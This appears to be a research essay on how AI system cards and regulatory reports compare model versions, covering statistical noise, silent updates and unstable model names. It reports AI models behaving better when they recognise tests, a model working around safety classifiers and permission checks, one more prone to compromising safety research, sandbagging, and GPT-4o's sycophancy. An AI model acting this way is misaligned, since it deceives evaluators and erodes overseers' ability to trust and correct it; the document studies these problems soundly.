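A good comparison between versions supports a narrow conclusion: on the developer's tests, in the developer's settings and around the time of release, one version gave a certain kind of answer more often than the other. Even this requires that both versions faced the same test and the same grader. The developer must also have made the same effort with each to draw out the behaviour, for example by allowing the same thinking time, and must have had the same safeguards switched on. Finally, there must be enough repetitions to separate a difference from noise. If the two results have margins of error m₁ and m₂, a difference d between them stands out when

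|d| > √(m₁² + m₂²)

The September card's main table on harmful requests is a good case to work through. Anthropic gave each model requests in seven languages and 16 areas of its usage policy, and counted the share of answers that did not help with the harm:

| Model | API, no system prompt | claude.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% (± 0.73) | 99.53% (± 0.08) |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% (± 0.16) | 98.54% (± 0.14) |
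| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% (± 0.15) | 99.20% (± 0.07) |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% (± 0.21) | 99.54% (± 0.07) |
| Mythos 5 | 97.09% (± 0.20) | – |

The test was the same for every row. According to a note under the table, the older models' results differ from those in earlier cards because of "routine evaluation updates". Readers can therefore compare Fable 5.1 with Fable 5 here, but not the new 94.67% with a figure from the June card.

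The models were not tested at quite the same reasoning effort. Fable 5.1 always reasons before it answers. For models that let users switch reasoning off, Anthropic averages the results with and without it, as it does for Opus and Sonnet models in its computer-use test. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are therefore better baselines, although the card's discussion of this table compares Fable 5.1 with Opus 5.

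Anthropic ran all of these tests without the extra safeguards it uses in production, such as real-time monitoring, so the API column compares the models almost on their own. The claude.ai column compares each model together with its system prompt, which Anthropic edits along with the model. Before launching Fable 5.1, for example, Anthropic added wording to the prompt to stop the model from describing self-harm as effective.

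The table also provides an unintended check on measurement noise, because Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights and should behave alike with the production safeguards off. Their API results differ by 0.15 points, well within the margins of error.

The gap between Fable 5.1 and Fable 5 is much larger, at 2.27 points. That is three times the combined margin of 0.76, so chance is unlikely to explain it. However, the margin for Fable 5.1 is unusually wide. If every answer were an independent trial, a margin that wide would mean the Fable 5.1 result was based on about a seventh as many answers as the Fable 5 result.

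The difference looks smaller than it is because the percentages are so close to 100. On the API without a system prompt, Fable 5 gave a harmful answer to 3.06% of the requests and Fable 5.1 to 5.33%, an increase of about three-quarters. On claude.ai the rates were nearly the same, at 0.46% and 0.47%. The change would therefore matter to a company that builds its own product on the API without a system prompt, but not to a claude.ai user.

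Anthropic attributes most of the shortfall against Opus 5 to questions about illegal drugs. In one case the model declined to name a dose for injection but then explained in detail how to inject more safely. The company says its grading is deliberately strict, and many of the answers it counted as harmful discouraged drug use. Someone who works in harm reduction might prefer the new model's answers. So the table is good evidence that the model changed, but fairly weak evidence that it became more dangerous.

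Other tables in the same card report tests with too few repetitions to distinguish small changes from chance. In long simulated conversations about suicide and self-harm, Mythos 5.1 responded appropriately in 60% of cases and Mythos 5 in 54%, each with a margin of 14 points. The six-point gap is well within the combined margin of about 20 points. Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5, scored 58%, only two points below Mythos 5.1. In a similar test on elections, Fable 5 scored 88% and Mythos 5 scored 93%, although any difference between them on the API should be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real six-point change, Anthropic would need roughly 1,060 independent conversations with each model. The company rightly calls the performance of Mythos 5.1 and Mythos 5 comparable, but readers who see only the percentages could easily mistake the rise from 54% to 60% for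 progress.

### Tests that models outgrow

A test stops showing progress once every model passes it. Fable 5.1 refused none of the harmless requests in Anthropic's main test on the API, and Fable 5 refused 0.01%, so the next model cannot noticeably improve on that result. Anthropic also describes its simulated influence campaign test as apparently saturated and treats the result as inconclusive. Developers also replace tests for other reasons. In September, Anthropic retired its conversations about influence operations and introduced a broader set in which even partial help with a harmful aim counts as a failure, so a lower score on the new set than on the old one would not mean the model had got worse.

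Developers can make results comparable again by running older models on the new test, as Anthropic does, but they choose how far back to go. All four older models in the table above date from June or July 2026, so the comparison covers three months. A test that every model passes can still detect a decline, because a fall from 100% to 90% would be obvious.

Comparing each model only with the one before it can miss a slow decline. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists cards for Gemini 3.5, 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash, dated between 19 May and 2 September 2026. Suppose each of four such models did two points worse than the one before, with a margin of error of three points. Each card could truthfully report that its model performed similarly to the previous one, even though the last model did six points worse than the first. Readers could not find this by adding up the published differences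 because, as Google DeepMind warns, its latest results are not directly comparable with those in earlier cards. Keeping the same reference model in the tables for several years would reveal the decline.

Comparisons between models can also mislead when a developer tests several internal versions of a model and publishes the highest score. Using that score is prudent when judging whether a model could be dangerous, because it guards against underestimating the danger, but it makes a comparison with another model misleading. Suppose that five versions all have a true score of 50% and that each measurement has a standard error of three points. The highest of the five measured scores will average about 53.5%, so the model will seem to beat an equally good predecessor that the company tested once. Anthropic's harmful-request table does not have this problem, because the company ran those tests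 only on the final snapshot. Other tests in the card used different versions. The influence campaign test, for instance, used a "helpful-only" variant, trained without safeguards, that customers never receive.

### When a model recognises the test

A model that can tell a test from ordinary use may behave better during the test. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues asked models to sort transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Schoen and colleagues tested whether models act on this knowledge by manipulating their awareness of being evaluated. Models took fewer covert actions when they believed they were being evaluated than when they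 did not.

Comparisons between versions can mislead if the newer model recognises tests more often. Suppose both versions misbehave in 1% of cases when they recognise a test and in 10% when they don't. The old version recognises 20% of the tests, so its measured rate is 0.20 × 1% + 0.80 × 10% = 8.2%. The new one recognises 60%, so its measured rate is 0.60 × 1% + 0.40 × 10% = 4.6%. The developer could report that misbehaviour had nearly halved, although the rate in ordinary use, where there is no test to recognise, would still be 10%.

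Developers now discuss the problem in their own documents. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "verbalized metagaming", in which a model reasons in writing about how someone will grade or reward it. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI expanded its discussion of limitations. It wrote that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and that readers should take the findings on evaluation awareness into account. It also clarified which of its alignment tests it had built after training the model. A model cannot have learned to pass a test that did not yet exist, though it may still recognise that it is being tested. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon report has a section on evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance among its tests for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

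Most of the direct evidence comes from occasional remarks in a model's written reasoning that a situation looks like a test. The absence of such remarks is becoming less informative. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling what appears in its reasoning, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. Training can also remove the remarks without removing the behaviour behind them, as Google found in a training run it described in October 2026.

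If two versions recognise a test equally often, a difference between their results can still be evidence about ordinary use. Developers can also study behaviour in real work, where there is no test to recognise. When Anthropic monitored its own staff's use of Mythos 5.1, it found cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, in fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions. But the card's summary gives no matching figure for Mythos 5, so it doesn't show whether the behaviour has become more common.

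### Behaviours without a test

A card can show a difference only in behaviour that the developer tested. OpenAI and Anthropic also publish model specs, which describe how they intend their models to behave (Anthropic calls its spec a constitution). Comparing a spec with a card should show whether the model behaves as intended, but Chan, of the AI governance research organisation GovAI, finds in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that many intended behaviours have no clearly matching test.

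The main example is OpenAI's card for GPT-5.3 Codex, a coding model. OpenAI intends its models to act within a scope the user has agreed to, which includes pausing to ask for approval when appropriate. The card discusses isolated environments and how the model avoids destroying data, but according to Chan, it does not clearly evaluate whether the model pauses to ask for approval. If the next version asked half as often, users would notice more unapproved actions, but a card with the same tests would show no change.

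Chan proposes that a system card should report a test for every behaviour in the spec or explain why there is none. Chan also proposes that developers publish results after release, perhaps as regular updates to the card, and collect accounts of serious violations in one place. Regular updates would be the most useful of these for studying change, because without them a card describes the system on a single date.

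Chan gives several good reasons to doubt how much these figures would reveal. A rise in adherence from 95% to 98% may mean little if the behaviour is vague or the test is poor, and outsiders would have trouble checking either number. Companies under pressure to show high scores might also drop difficult promises from their specs or word them loosely, which would raise measured adherence by lowering the standard. The requirement to explain missing tests is less open to this problem because it doesn't involve a score, and it would at least let readers distinguish behaviour that hadn't changed from behaviour that nobody had tested.

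### Regressions beneath a reassuring summary

Readers may not notice a test result even when the developer publishes it. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, by the Norwegian research organisation Simula, compares that card with four earlier Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. At the time, Anthropic had switched both models off worldwide because of a US export-control directive, so outsiders had little but documents to examine. The analysis concludes that the card disclosed several safety regressions "quietly beneath a reassuring headline".

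Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes tests by the UK government's AI safety institute. Simula reports that in these tests, the model was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research. In its launch announcement, however, Anthropic described the model's level of misaligned behaviour as "low, and similar to that of Opus 4.8".

Both statements can be true, because the announcement refers to an overall level. If an audit averages 30 equally weighted behaviours and one of them rises from 1% to 7%, the average goes up by only 0.2 percentage points. Simula's summary does not give the rates behind the ratio, and a sevenfold rise from one case in 10,000 is less worrying than the same rise from one in 100. Still, a reader who saw only the announcement's paragraph on alignment would not have known that an outside tester had found the increase.

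Simula states that Mythos 5 and its safeguards were worse at blocking prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads, such as a web page. But Digital Applied cites the same system card as showing that adaptive attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time, compared with 2.09% for Opus 4.8. Simula's claim therefore does not hold in all settings, though it may be right about others, such as web browsing.

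Simula also found that the handling of self-harm risks had declined. In a later test of the same model, reported in the September card, Mythos 5 scored 54%, the lowest of five models. Opus 5 scored highest, but the 15-point gap between them is slightly smaller than the combined margin of error. The result also cannot confirm a decline from an earlier version, because none of the other models came out before Mythos 5. On claude.ai, with its system prompt, Fable 5 scored 100%. If the model did get worse, the people most exposed were probably users of other companies' products built on it.

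The criticism of a hidden safeguard is correct for the first version of the card. Anthropic wrote there that it would limit the model's effectiveness on requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them, and that "these safeguards will not be visible to the user". Simula's summary says they reduce performance on "advanced tasks", which is broader than Anthropic's description. On 11 June, two days after publication, Anthropic updated the card to describe a different safeguard, which passes requests about frontier model development to an Opus model, and recorded the revision in the change log. Anyone comparing Fable 5 with its predecessor on these requests would need to know which safeguard was active at the time.

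Anthropic has a good defence. It published the unfavourable results, including one from an outside tester, where Simula could read them. Anthropic itself disclosed the hidden safeguard, which users would have had great difficulty proving existed. Simula also found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5, and judged that Anthropic gave more information than OpenAI or Google about how its models compare with others and about test material that had leaked into training data. Burying a regression on a late page still gives researchers more to work with than leaving it out.

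That defence works better for specialists than for the customers and journalists who read only the summary of a 319-page document. It also does not address Simula's complaint that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the card's strongest benchmark results, which depend on Anthropic's internal test software, very large amounts of computing power or settings unavailable in the public API. For those results, readers have to trust the company's figures for the improvement as well as its description of it.

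Anthropic's later summaries are more direct. Three weeks after the Fable 5 card, Anthropic wrote near the start of the Sonnet 5 card that alignment risk was very low "though higher than for previous Sonnet models". The summary of the September card states that Mythos 5.1 gives undesirable responses to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent models and is less honest under pressure. It also raises the company's estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment, from "very low" to "low". Anthropic attributes this change to greater uncertainty after recent incidents in cybersecurity tests, but a reader who compared only the two ratings might conclude that the new model was more dangerous than the old one.

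## Whether the system tested is the system people use

A system card describes a model around its release date. People keep using the model for months, usually under the same name, while the company changes the software around it and sometimes retrains the model itself. So even if the company tested the system it released, people may be using a different one a week later.

### One name, many systems

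Software that uses a model through an API must specify the model by name. Some names refer to a snapshot, a fixed version of the model. Others are aliases, stable names that the company can point to a newer snapshot when it chooses, so customers get the new version without editing their software.

The Chinese developer DeepSeek has offered the name "deepseek-chat" continuously since May 2024. In DeepSeek's release notes, Abraham and Bucknall found ten releases under that name over nineteen months. Because DeepSeek disclosed these changes, anyone who knows the date of a test can look up which release was live. But a test result that gives only the name could refer to any of the ten. Google and Anthropic also tell customers that their model aliases move to newer versions.

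Chatbot users have even less information, because they rarely see anything more precise than a product name. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT during the model's first year. Each update involved new training, but the model kept the same name.

The other layers can differ too, even between two companies that offer the same model on the same day. Microsoft's Azure service applies content filters to OpenAI's models by default, but OpenAI's own API does not apply them. Numerical precision also varies. Rounding a model's numbers to fewer digits makes it faster and cheaper to run but sometimes changes its output. Together AI, which runs other developers' models for customers, publishes the precision it uses for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, while its competitor Groq runs the same weights but does not disclose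 its precision.

### What a stable name would have to do

Ordinary software has largely solved this problem. A security warning lists the affected versions of a program, and users can check whether they have one. This works because a published version does not change. Git, the system most programmers use to track their code, goes further by calculating each saved version's identifier from its contents, so any change to the contents also changes the identifier.

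Ristea and Mavroudis turn this into a definition. Let r(i; c) be the configuration that someone reaches by using the name i in circumstances c, such as a particular date, country or type of account. The name is stable over a set of circumstances C if

r(i; c) = s for every c in C

where s is a single configuration. A name can be stable for a week and not for a year, or stable for American users and not for Europeans.

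Suppose a developer reports that its model refuses 98% of requests for help with weapons. On Ristea and Mavroudis's analysis, the developer is claiming both that some configuration refused 98% of the requests and that people who use the model's name will reach that configuration. If the name is unstable, the first claim may be true of some system, but nobody can tell which. Ristea and Mavroudis call such a claim "unbound".

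Test results are hard to reuse when a company can change a system without changing its name. If a second laboratory repeats a test and gets a different result, the first result may have been wrong, the methods may have differed, or the system may have changed. A name that always referred to the same version would rule out the last explanation. An auditor who certifies a model before release has a similar problem, because neither the auditor nor a regulator can later establish whether the certificate still applies. They can repeat the audit on a fixed schedule or rely on the company's assurance that the model hasn't changed.

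However, the definition concerns configurations, and two different configurations can behave identically. Replacing a broken server with a working one changes the configuration, but users may get the same distribution of answers. Ristea and Mavroudis allow for this by counting only "materially different" configurations, though an outsider usually can't tell which differences are material. An unstable name is therefore a reason to distrust a comparison, but it isn't evidence that behaviour has changed.

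### A test of OpenAI's fingerprints

OpenAI's older API returns a short code with each answer, the system_fingerprint, which is a more detailed clue to the system in use than the model's name. OpenAI says the code identifies the configuration that handled the request, and advises developers to treat a new code as a sign that something has changed.

Ristea and Mavroudis tested whether this code could serve as a stable reference. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they sent the same prompt to six OpenAI model names in batches of 100, using one American account. They set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero and fixed the seed that determines the remaining random choices. They collected 69,600 observations, 11,600 for each name.

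| Model name | Different fingerprints | Share of the most common one |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, alias | 223 | 7.2% |
| GPT-4.1, snapshot of 14 April 2025 | 163 | 8.4% |
| GPT-4o, alias | 137 | 10.4% |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of 6 August 2024 | 129 | 10.2% |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of 20 November 2024 | 77 | 14.8% |
| GPT-4o, snapshot of 13 May 2024 | 37 | 18.8% |

Every model name returned many different fingerprints, including the four dated snapshots, which customers choose because they expect them not to change. The fingerprints did contain some information about which model was answering. The alias gpt-4o shared 121 fingerprints with the August 2024 snapshot and none with the other two GPT-4o snapshots, which is consistent with OpenAI's documentation of which snapshot the alias pointed to.

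Ristea and Mavroudis conclude that even dated model names do not lead to a consistent configuration. The test provides strong evidence that the fingerprint field cannot serve as a reference, but much weaker evidence about the models' behaviour, because it counted fingerprints and not differences in the answers. OpenAI has never published exactly what a fingerprint covers, so many of the 37 fingerprints for the steadiest snapshot may stand for groups of servers that run the same model in almost the same way. The question may soon matter less, because OpenAI has marked the field as deprecated and its newer API does not return it.

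### What nine providers disclose

Abraham and Bucknall's Silent Updates Scorecard assesses how much OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21 publish about such changes. One person answered 29 questions about each of the nine companies, using public documents, archived web pages and ordinary API access. A co-author then checked whether the evidence supported the scores, but did not rescore the companies.

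| What the company provides | Companies |
|---|---|
| Model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results in figures | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between versions | 6 of 9 |
| A documented snapshot that customers can keep using | 5 of 9 |
| A central list of which snapshot each alias points to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety document that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9, in part |
| A way for outsiders to link a response to its evaluation | 0 of 9 |

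Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of them discloses which snapshot is behind it at a given time.

OpenAI scored highest, with 23 of 37 points, and Meta lowest, with 8. The totals are the least useful part, since they depend on how many points Abraham and Bucknall gave each question and on one person's judgment. The zeros are more reliable because whenever every company failed a question, they searched for a counterexample before accepting the result. They stress that a low score reflects what a company publishes and is not evidence of deception.

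The paper's worked example is OpenAI's GPT-5. OpenAI published a 40-page system card with safety scores for variants it called gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main. API customers, however, call dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07. OpenAI did not state in the card which snapshot produced which scores, so a customer could read that gpt-5-main had done well in a category and still not know whether the model in their own product was the one tested. The customer also could not tell which version of OpenAI's usage policy applied during the test, because the policy covers the whole service and is not tied to a model version.

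Anthropic is the company that partly identifies which model version it tested. Since the Claude 4.6 generation it has given each model a fixed identifier, and it said in the Claude Opus 4.7 card that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. The identification is only partial because some of the dangerous-capability scores are the highest among several internal versions.

Both companies score zero in the last row, which hides this difference between them. Anthropic's customers can match a model to its card if they trust the company, while OpenAI's customers could not have done so for GPT-5 even with complete trust. Both score zero because Abraham and Bucknall require a way to verify that the weights, system prompt and filters in use match those in the evaluation, which is a much higher standard than naming the snapshot. Verification matters even when a company has no wish to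 mislead anyone, because the company can be wrong about what it is serving, as Anthropic found in 2025.

### GPT-4o in April 2025

The best-documented case of a model changing while its name stayed the same is an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI trains its models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

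Before launch, the new version generally did well on OpenAI's standard test sets, and a small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. The company's safety tests dealt mostly with malicious users, and none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI weighed their doubts against the favourable results and launched the update.

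The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and asked ChatGPT for affirmations celebrating hunger, which it wrote. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong, and late that night it edited the system prompt to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

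Within a week, the name "GPT-4o" had referred to at least three configurations in ChatGPT: the old model, the new model, and the new model with an altered prompt. During the rollout and the rollback, two people who asked the same question at the same moment could have been using different configurations. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first account of the episode.

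OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it later admitted that its release notes contained too little information. OpenAI publishes system cards for big launches, so an update it considered small would not normally have had one.

The episode also shows that a company can test the right system and still miss a change in its behaviour. OpenAI tested the model it went on to release, including with users in the live product. It missed the change because it was not measuring sycophancy, and sycophantic answers scored well on the closest measure it had, which was whether users liked the answers. If OpenAI had published those results, readers would have seen an improvement.

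OpenAI's first account of the update blamed too much attention to short-term feedback. Its second, on 2 May, added that testers had raised doubts, that OpenAI had no tests for sycophancy and that it had failed to announce the update. Someone who read only the first account would have known what went wrong in training, but not that testers had warned OpenAI.

### Grok's instructions

xAI's chatbot Grok misbehaved in public at least three times in 2025 after changes to its instructions. In February it briefly ignored sources that accused Elon Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation, and one of xAI's founders blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without approval.

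On 14 May 2025, Grok began inserting claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa into its replies on X. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* describes users who received such replies after asking about a baseball player's salary and the name of a streaming service. xAI said that someone had altered the prompt at about 3:15 that morning. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) quotes the company as saying that its review process "was circumvented". AFP's *Musk's xAI blames 'unauthorized' tweak for 'white genocide' posts* (2025) lists the remedies xAI promised, including round-the-clock monitoring and making the prompts public.

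Public prompts should make changes of this kind visible, and for a few weeks they seemed to. In early July, xAI instructed Grok to assume that media viewpoints are biased. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) could report the new instruction on 8 July in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*.

By then a second change was already causing much worse behaviour. An update elsewhere in the software had brought back old instructions late on 7 July, according to the xAI statement quoted in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025). Grok praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies, sometimes without prompting. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the bot. The company then tested the instructions to find the cause and blamed three passages, including a statement that Grok was not afraid to offend politically correct people and an instruction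 to reflect the tone of the post it was answering.

The software developer Simon Willison looked for the first of these passages in xAI's published prompts and did not find it, he wrote in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*. xAI updated the published prompts by hand, so they could differ from the ones Grok was using. Outsiders trying to explain the behaviour could see only the published changes, such as the one about the media or the directive that xAI removed on 8 July, according to NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025). xAI blamed text that outsiders had never seen. It may be right, but nobody outside the company could repeat its experiments to find out whether the published changes had also contributed.

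### Faults in Claude

Anthropic's problems in 2025 began with the equipment that runs its models. The company serves Claude on three kinds of chip, from Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and tries to make the answers equally good on all of them. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (McAllister, 2025) sets out Anthropic's explanation of why they were not:

- From 5 August, the company's routing software sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer documents. At first this affected about 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load, on 29 August, raised the share to 16% in the worst hour two days later.
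- From 25 August, a wrong setting on Google chips occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or errors into code.
- At about the same time, new code exposed a hidden fault in the software that prepares Claude for Google's chips. A model writes by calculating a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. Some steps of the calculation used 16-bit numbers and others 32-bit numbers, so they could disagree about which candidate was the most probable, and sometimes the best one dropped out altogether.

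None of these faults involved new weights or a new model name. Exposure also depended on where customers bought access. At its peak, the routing fault affected 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests through Amazon's service and less than 0.0004% through Google's. About 30% of users of the programming tool Claude Code had at least one message sent to the wrong server. A fault that affects few messages can still affect many people, because each person sends many messages. If each message had an independent 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sent 45 messages would have a 30% chance of having at least one misrouted.

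Anthropic's own evaluations did not pick up the decline users were describing, perhaps because a fault that affects few requests barely changes the average score. Suppose Claude normally completes 80% of the tasks in a test, but only 70% when requests go to the wrong server. If 0.8% of requests are affected, the average falls by 0.08 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting that, Anthropic would need about 3.9 million answers from before the fault and as many from after it. If 16% are affected, the average falls by 1.6 points and about 9,800 answers from each period would be enough, provided the test requests are routed the same way as everyone else's. Anthropic responded by making its tests more sensitive and running them continuously on the systems customers use.

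Anthropic's public explanation changed as the company learned more. On 9 September, Anthropic reported in *Model output quality* (2025), a log on its status page, that the first fault had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. That may be correct as an average over the month. Readers learned about the 16% peak and the 30% of Claude Code users affected eight days later.

A second series of problems, in spring 2026, was confined to products built around the model. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

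| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude reasoned less by default, to answer faster | 4 March | 7 April |
| A bug kept deleting Claude's earlier reasoning after a session had been idle for an hour | 26 March | 10 April |
| The system prompt told Claude to keep its messages short | 16 April | 20 April |

Someone who used Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code throughout this period would have experienced six changes in under seven weeks, counting the repairs. Anthropic clearly announced only the first, in a message inside the product. The API was unaffected, so an outsider who tested Opus 4.6 through it would have found nothing wrong. Willison notes that Anthropic has published an archive of system prompts for its chat products since 2024, but the archive doesn't help outsiders check a prompt in Claude Code.

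Anthropic had tested the instruction to be brief for several weeks and found no decline. It ran a broader set of tests only after the complaints, and one of them showed a 3% drop. The idle-session bug was hard to find partly because Anthropic's staff were not using quite the same product as the public. An experiment that ran only inside the company made the bug difficult to reproduce, and a separate change to how the program displayed reasoning hid it in most sessions. Anthropic has since promised that more of its employees will use exactly the same version as the public.

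### Changes that nobody notices

These accounts are good evidence that a system's behaviour can change while its name stays the same, and that the developer's own tests can miss the change, because companies have little reason to invent such embarrassing failures. Their explanations of the cause deserve more caution, since outsiders can't examine the logs or repeat the experiments. Still, the explanations often include useful details that outsiders could not have worked out, such as Anthropic's disclosure that a routing fault affected 0.8% of requests in early August.

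The accounts contain much less information about how much behaviour changed. OpenAI did not publish the rate of sycophantic answers before and after its update, and xAI did not give the number of offensive replies. Anthropic disclosed what share of requests the routing fault affected, but not how much worse those answers were. The 3% drop from the instruction to be brief is an exception, but it comes from a single test.

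Users also helped expose nearly all of these faults. A change gets a public explanation of this kind only if people notice it, their complaints stand out from the usual feedback, and the company finds the cause and decides to publish it. Anthropic says the complaints of March 2026 were at first hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Changes that users enjoy are even less likely to be exposed. The people who tried the sycophantic GPT-4o before its launch tended to like it, and a milder version of the update might have stayed in place for months.

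Careful outsiders have trouble detecting small changes too. In *Test Before You Deploy*, Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a database function. Its code passed all their checks one day and failed a security check the next. They suggest that Anthropic had silently changed its infrastructure, but chance is at least as good an explanation, because they ran each prompt only three to five times. If an unchanged model made that mistake in one attempt out of ten and they tried four times a day, they would see a day with no failures followed by a day with at least one more than a fifth of the time.

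The number of accounts a company publishes doesn't reliably show how often its systems change. A company that publishes none may have systems that rarely change, or it may have overlooked faults or kept quiet about them. After the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI promised to announce even subtle updates to ChatGPT, but outsiders can't easily check whether it has left any out.

Regulators face this problem when they investigate a system that the company has already altered. In late December 2025, reports emerged that Grok could generate sexualised images of minors, and the European Commission opened proceedings under the DSA. Ristea and Mavroudis point out that it remains unclear which version of Grok produced the images and which version xAI deployed as a fix. The Commission could test how Grok behaves now, but it would have no earlier version to compare it with.

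## What risk assessments under the Digital Services Act show about change

A yearly report on each large service ought to help regulators in cases like Grok's. Under Recital 85 of the DSA, successive risk assessments should build on each other and "show the evolution of the risks identified". The Commission cited that passage in a dispute described in the European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the European Commission's refusal to give public access* (2025). So far, the reports document changes in how companies describe risks, and sometimes in their rules, but they rarely contain a figure that would show that a system now treats the same inputs differently.

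### The yearly cycle

The yearly assessment must cover risks that arise from the design, functioning and use of a service, including its algorithms, according to the *Report on systemic risks and mitigations* (2026) by the European Board for Digital Services, which brings together the EU's national regulators. The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks it finds. An independent auditor checks its compliance at least once a year, and the company must publish the assessment and the audit report within three months of receiving the audit report.

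The company must also assess risks before it launches a feature likely to have a "critical impact" on them. Albert (2025) points out in *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* that TikTok overlooked this step with its TikTok Lite Rewards programme, which it later withdrew from the EU. An early assessment could be the best record of a behaviour change, since the company has to make it while the old system is still running. But the company is the first to decide whether a launch is critical. The auditors of AliExpress, Booking.com and Google Search recommended clearer internal policies on when to carry out an early assessment, but did not suggest that any particular launch should have had one.

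Companies may remove confidential business information from the public version, along with anything that could expose security weaknesses, undermine public security or harm users. They must send the Commission the full text and justify the redactions.

The public version of an assessment can appear long after the regulator receives it. The Commission received X's first assessment on 14 September 2023, and X published a redacted version more than 14 months later, on 27 November 2024, the last day allowed. The gap has since narrowed. X's 2025 report came out in November of that year and contains data up to June. In the first public round, some companies released their 2024 reports and others released only those for 2023.

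The reports describe risks but don't track them over time, because the law only requires companies to assess how severe and how probable each risk is. It doesn't require them to report specific indicators every year or keep the same method.

### What reviewers of successive rounds found

The longest comparison is *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments*, by the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL), a civil society organisation in The Hague. It compares the reports of Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube from 2023 to 2025, with a focus on fundamental rights. Each report is over 100 pages long. The later ones were better organised, and all but YouTube's now have a section on fundamental rights, but ECNL saw no meaningful improvement in the content.

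One of its examples is TikTok, which rated its remaining risk to fundamental rights as "Medium" in the third year without explaining which rights were most affected or how it had reached the rating. X sorts its risks into three tiers but doesn't disclose the thresholds between them. Without thresholds, readers can learn little from an unchanged rating about whether the risk has changed. Suppose a company scores severity and probability from 1 to 5, multiplies them, and calls any result from 8 to 14 "medium". If the probability of a risk with a severity of 4 rose from 2 to 3, its score would rise from 8 to 12, but the published rating would be the same.

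The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD) concentrated on elections and public debate. Reich and Calabrese (2025), in *Civic Discourse and Electoral Processes*, reviewed the first published reports from Meta, Google, TikTok and X for the two groups. The follow-up, *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), adds LinkedIn and rates the reports of November 2025 on a five-point scale from "very weak" to "very strong":

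| Company | Analysis of the service's own design | Breadth of risks to public debate | Whether outsiders can assess mitigation | Openness about governance and consultation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | Weak | Weak | Very weak | Weak |
| Google | Weak | Limited | Weak | Limited |
| LinkedIn | Limited | Weak | Weak | Limited |
| TikTok | Limited | Weak | Weak | Weak |
| X | Limited | Limited | Weak | Weak |

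No company scored above "limited", the middle of the scale, and Liberties and EPD conclude that the second round brought no substantive progress. However, they gave no scores for the first round, saying only that it did badly on all four counts, and they have no category for a report that got better or worse. If Google had moved from "very weak" to "weak" on mitigation, readers of the review could not tell. The question they asked that is most relevant to behaviour change was whether companies explain year-over-year changes "through data rather than methodological refinements alone", but they report the answer only as part of the general rating for mitigation.

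The other reviews reached similar conclusions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute found few specific metrics in the first round. ECNL's work on that round also contributed to a March 2025 analysis by a coalition, the DSA Civil Society Coordination Group. ECNL now cites both reviews as evidence of crucial gaps in methods and supporting data. These reviews are not fully independent of each other, and several come from groups that campaign for more disclosure. Their ratings depend on judgment, but anyone can check whether a report contains a baseline.

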